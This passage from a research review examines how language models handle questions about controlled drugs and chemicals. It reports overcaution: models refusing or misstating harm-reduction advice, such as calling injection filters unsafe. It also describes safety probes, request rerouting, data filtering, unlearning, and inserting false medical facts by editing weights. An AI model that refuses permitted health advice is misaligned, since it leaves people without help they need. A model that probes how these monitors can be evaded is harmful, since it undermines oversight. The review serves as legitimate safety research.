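The 74.8% includes partial help, and "obtaining" may include lawful purchase by a laboratory, so the figure is not the rate at which models gave complete instructions for a crime. Still, the models refused fewer than a quarter of the requests about controlled or toxic compounds.

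Knowing that a compound was regulated made little difference to whether models helped. When a model mentioned a compound's regulatory status in one conversation, it gave substantive help in the other conversation 73.2% of the time, compared with 77.8% when it didn't. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 17 percentage points less help to 8 more, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash mentioned regulatory status about equally often, but Kimi gave substantive help in 96% of its answers and Gemini in 10%. The rate was 34% for GPT-5.5 and between 94% and 100% for the Claude models.

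Such rankings depend heavily on the questions and the model versions. In *Forbidden Science* (2025), an earlier test of scientific questions with possible harmful uses, Claude was the most cautious model and refused most of the questions, while Mistral tried to answer all of them.

Shao and colleagues also asked eight models about four chemicals that the law lists as precursors, or ingredients for making other substances. Asked directly, the models called them precursors in 44 of 64 answers. When asked only what each chemical was, they mentioned this in 4 of 64. Four chemicals are a small sample, but the pattern resembles the Tylenol letters, in which models failed to use facts they could state when asked.

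### When caution does harm

Harm reduction is a public health approach to making drug use less dangerous for people who haven't stopped. *HRIPBench* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,160 questions based on harm-reduction websites. Most were yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is safe to drive after taking a particular drug. Ten of the models answered 82% to 89% of the yes-or-no questions correctly.

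Most of the models' errors were overcautious. GPT-4.1's scores imply that it answered "no" to 22% of the questions whose correct answer was "yes", but "yes" to only about 3% of those whose correct answer was "no". OpenBio-70B, a medical model, labeled most things unsafe and scored 59%. Users can't tell which risks matter most if a model labels everything unsafe.

The dangerous errors were rarer. Accuracy on numerical questions about doses and timing was often below 60%. OpenAI's o4-mini described combining opioids and ketamine as low risk under medical supervision, but the reference source rates the combination as dangerous because someone who passes out may choke on vomit. When the researchers gave the models passages from the harm-reduction websites, these severe underestimates of risk disappeared, but milder ones became more common. The passages also raised yes-or-no accuracy in nine models,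 to as much as 95%, though the test was easier because its questions came from the same websites.

In *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models*, Choo, Smith and colleagues (2026) asked four chatbots about wheel filters, which remove particles and bacteria from drugs before injection. They scored the answers against advice from specialist services. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87%, ChatGPT-4o 77%, a DeepSeek R1 model 22% and Llama 4 18%. The DeepSeek and Llama models refused to explain how to use a filter.

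The DeepSeek model also called filters unreliable and unsafe. This is worse than a refusal, because someone who believed it might inject without a filter. The study used only 12 questions and tested the chatbots in July 2025, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. But it shows how refusing to discuss drug use can withhold advice that prevents infections.

Outright refusals of ordinary medical questions are rare. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on 400 open questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused most often, in about 16 of 3,600 answers (0.44%), and 14 of those refusals were in Swahili or Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Over-refusal therefore seems concentrated in sensitive subjects and less common languages, so an overall average can hide it.

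A model can also withhold information without refusing. *Who's Asking?* (Kaur, Ayad and colleagues, 2025) took 5,107 questions from an online forum for people recovering from opioid addiction and had a model rewrite each one as if a patient, a caregiver or a practitioner were asking. Five models gave patients and caregivers answers with 19% less knowledge content than practitioners got, but 17% more support. A shorter answer isn't always worse, since a frightened parent may need simpler language, but patients and caregivers are the least likely to have another source for what the answer leaves out.

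### Detecting dangerous requests from activations

Because refusals are so uneven, developers add classifiers that check conversations independently of the model's own decision to answer. Some of these are linear probes on the model's activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, describes probes for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They work in four steps:

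1. The main model processes the conversation as usual.
2. The probe computes a harm score from the activations at each token.
3. The system averages the scores of neighbouring tokens, so that a single alarming word has less influence.
4. If the result exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the exchange.

The probes add little computation because they use activations the model has already computed. For Gemma 3 27B, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probes performed about as well as separately trained classifiers on a fixed set of known attacks, but this test does not measure how well they would work against attackers who adapt.

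The researchers set the threshold so that the probes would block 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot use. As with the prescription checker in Shanghai, most alarms would be false if real problems were rare. If the system caught 90 of 100 dangerous conversations among a million harmless ones, it would also block 1,000 harmless ones, and only about 8% of those it blocked would be dangerous. It could block far more than 0.1% of harmless conversations with toxicologists or poison-control nurses, because WildChat consists mostly of conversations unlike theirs.

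A probe that detects one kind of misuse doesn't necessarily detect another. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes that detect hacking requests, and says that extending them to biological weapons would require suitable training data, clear policies and separate evaluations. Probes for controlled drugs would presumably require the same, including a policy that distinguishes lawful prescribing from diversion to the illegal market.

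### Sending requests to a weaker model

A system can respond to a warning by sending the request to a less capable model instead of blocking it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used classifiers to send certain requests about biology, chemistry and hacking to Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, and that Anthropic expected to reroute some legitimate scientific work too. According to *Behold Mythos!*, users saw a message when the weaker model answered, and could set Fable 5 to refuse instead.

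A weaker answer is better than none for a chemist with a legitimate question. The method also makes sense when the danger comes from advanced scientific reasoning. It would make little difference when someone asks which pills in the cupboard are opioids, since almost any model can answer that.

In August, Anthropic changed the classifiers to reduce false alarms. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that biology blocks fell by about 85%, but work such as virology and toxicology remained restricted. *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that Fable 5 still restricted some requests about drug development. The 85% is a relative figure from Anthropic's own tests. It doesn't measure the share of harmless questions the classifiers still blocked or the number of dangerous ones they missed.

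### Would a drug-class signal help?

None of the studies of drug-class representations in earlier sections tested whether these representations could be used to detect misuse. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026), a small project, comes closer. It compared refusals with sparse features and included questions about several illegal drugs. In a Gemma model, features associated with refusal were active on 82 of 100 harmless biology prompts that the model answered. DeLeeuw suggests that these features may detect biology in general, not danger. A misuse detector based on them would often flag harmless pharmacology questions.

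Gemma 2 also refused 25% to 50% of questions about growing psilocybin mushrooms but none of the more hazardous biology questions. DeLeeuw takes this as a sign that refusals follow legal status and cultural taboo more than biological danger. Legal status can't be the whole explanation, because the model refused no questions about growing cannabis, which is in the same US legal category. Each combination of drug and question type had only three or four prompts, so a single answer could change a rate by 25 percentage points or more. The project did not train a probe for drug classes.

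Even a perfectly accurate drug-class probe could not identify misuse on its own. It would give a nurse's question about morphine and a trafficker's question about morphine the same label, because both concern an opioid. Its output could still be useful when combined with a measure of the user's intent.

Shao and colleagues built a system along these lines, but it identifies compounds from official registries and chemical structure, not from a language model's activations. A small language model classifies each request as descriptive, protective, transformative (changing or making a substance) or about acquiring one. The system allows descriptive and protective requests for any compound. It blocks the other two kinds if it has flagged the compound, and holds them for human review if the evidence is incomplete.

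In a test with 82 drugs that the US government began controlling after 2016, the system blocked 93.9% of requests to make or obtain them and held the rest for review. Across all compounds, it allowed 98.3% of descriptive and protective requests. But it blocked or held 25.1% of requests to make or obtain the comparison compounds, which would be a nuisance in a working laboratory. The researchers wrote the requests from 64 templates and had examined the wording during development, so real conversations would probably produce more errors.

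The system's decision depends on the action and not the person, so it could stop a hospital pharmacist ordering morphine as well as a trafficker. Chemical similarity is also a limited guide to new drugs. In a test on drugs later added to the control list, similarity to drugs already controlled flagged 57 of 58 with a familiar core structure but only 33 of 49 with a new one.

*Aletheia* (2026), an offline diagnostic assistant for clinics with few resources, uses a simpler version of the same idea. Its screen refuses a request only if the text contains both a hazard word and a sign that the user is asking for something, such as a dose. Screening for hazard words alone would block ordinary notes about medicines that a patient has already received. The screen made no mistakes on 21 test questions, but a screen with a 10% error rate would have about an 11% chance of doing the same.

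### Removing medical knowledge

Developers can try to produce a model that lacks the knowledge to answer dangerous requests, instead of detecting those requests. Unlearning trains a finished model to lose its knowledge of a subject, while data filtering removes text about the subject before training.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared two ways of filtering training data to remove medicine while keeping biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, which had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to learn much about weapons. The first method left out whole documents about medicine. The second removed only the medical tokens, so a news story could stay in the training text without its one sentence about opioids.

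To find those tokens, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. They selected about 600 features with medical descriptions and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, then extended the label to related neighbouring tokens. They used these labels to train a classifier that needs much less compute, and ran it over the full training text.

Filtering reduced the models' medical knowledge. On medical text, the largest model trained with hidden medical tokens did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and the one trained without medical tokens gave answers to consumer health questions that were about ten times less correct. One model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Performance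 fell slightly in biology but did not change in other sciences or the humanities.

Training the models on medical text again could restore the knowledge. The researchers measured how much text the models needed to match an unfiltered model, and compared filtering with RMU, a leading unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on the unwanted subject.

| Method used on the 1.8-billion-parameter model | Medical text needed, relative to unlearning |
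|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 1 |
| Leaving out medical documents | 1.5 |
| Showing medical tokens but not training the model to predict them | 3 |
| Hiding medical tokens | 13 |

RMU made the model worse at medical text than filtering did, but its performance recovered almost immediately once retraining began. This suggests that unlearning had hidden much of the knowledge without erasing it. Recovery was slower after filtering, but still possible. Rathi and Radford report a similar advantage in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filtered out text related to biological threats. Its 6.9-billion-parameter model was ten times more resistant to retraining than models protected by the best methods applied after training.

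Such broad filtering would be unacceptable for a medical chatbot, because a model that scores near chance on medical exams can't be trusted with indications, contraindications or overdose symptoms. A narrower filter would run into the problem raised by the nurse's question, since the text that explains how opioids kill also explains how to prevent an overdose. Models already do worse on contraindications than on indications, and removing passages about toxicity could widen that gap.

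Filtering also makes it harder for a model to distinguish between medical subjects. A linear probe could separate medical from non-medical tokens in the filtered models almost as well as in an unfiltered one, and the models trained with hidden medical tokens learned to refuse medical questions more readily. But probes on the filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wants a filtered model to refuse some questions about opioids but answer others about antibiotics might therefore find that it can't tell the two subjects apart.

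Newer work still uses medicine as the test subject. *DETER* (2026) removes the most strongly medical documents, up to 20% of the training text, and also suppresses medical knowledge during training. This is a reasonable way to study removal, but a filter for real use would need to be much more selective.

Someone with access to a model's weights can also replace correct medical facts with false ones. In 2024, Tianyu Han and colleagues reported inserting false biomedical facts into a language model by changing 1.1% of its weights, while maintaining its performance on other biomedical tasks. A hospital that checked such a model only with a general medical exam could therefore miss a false statement about a single drug.
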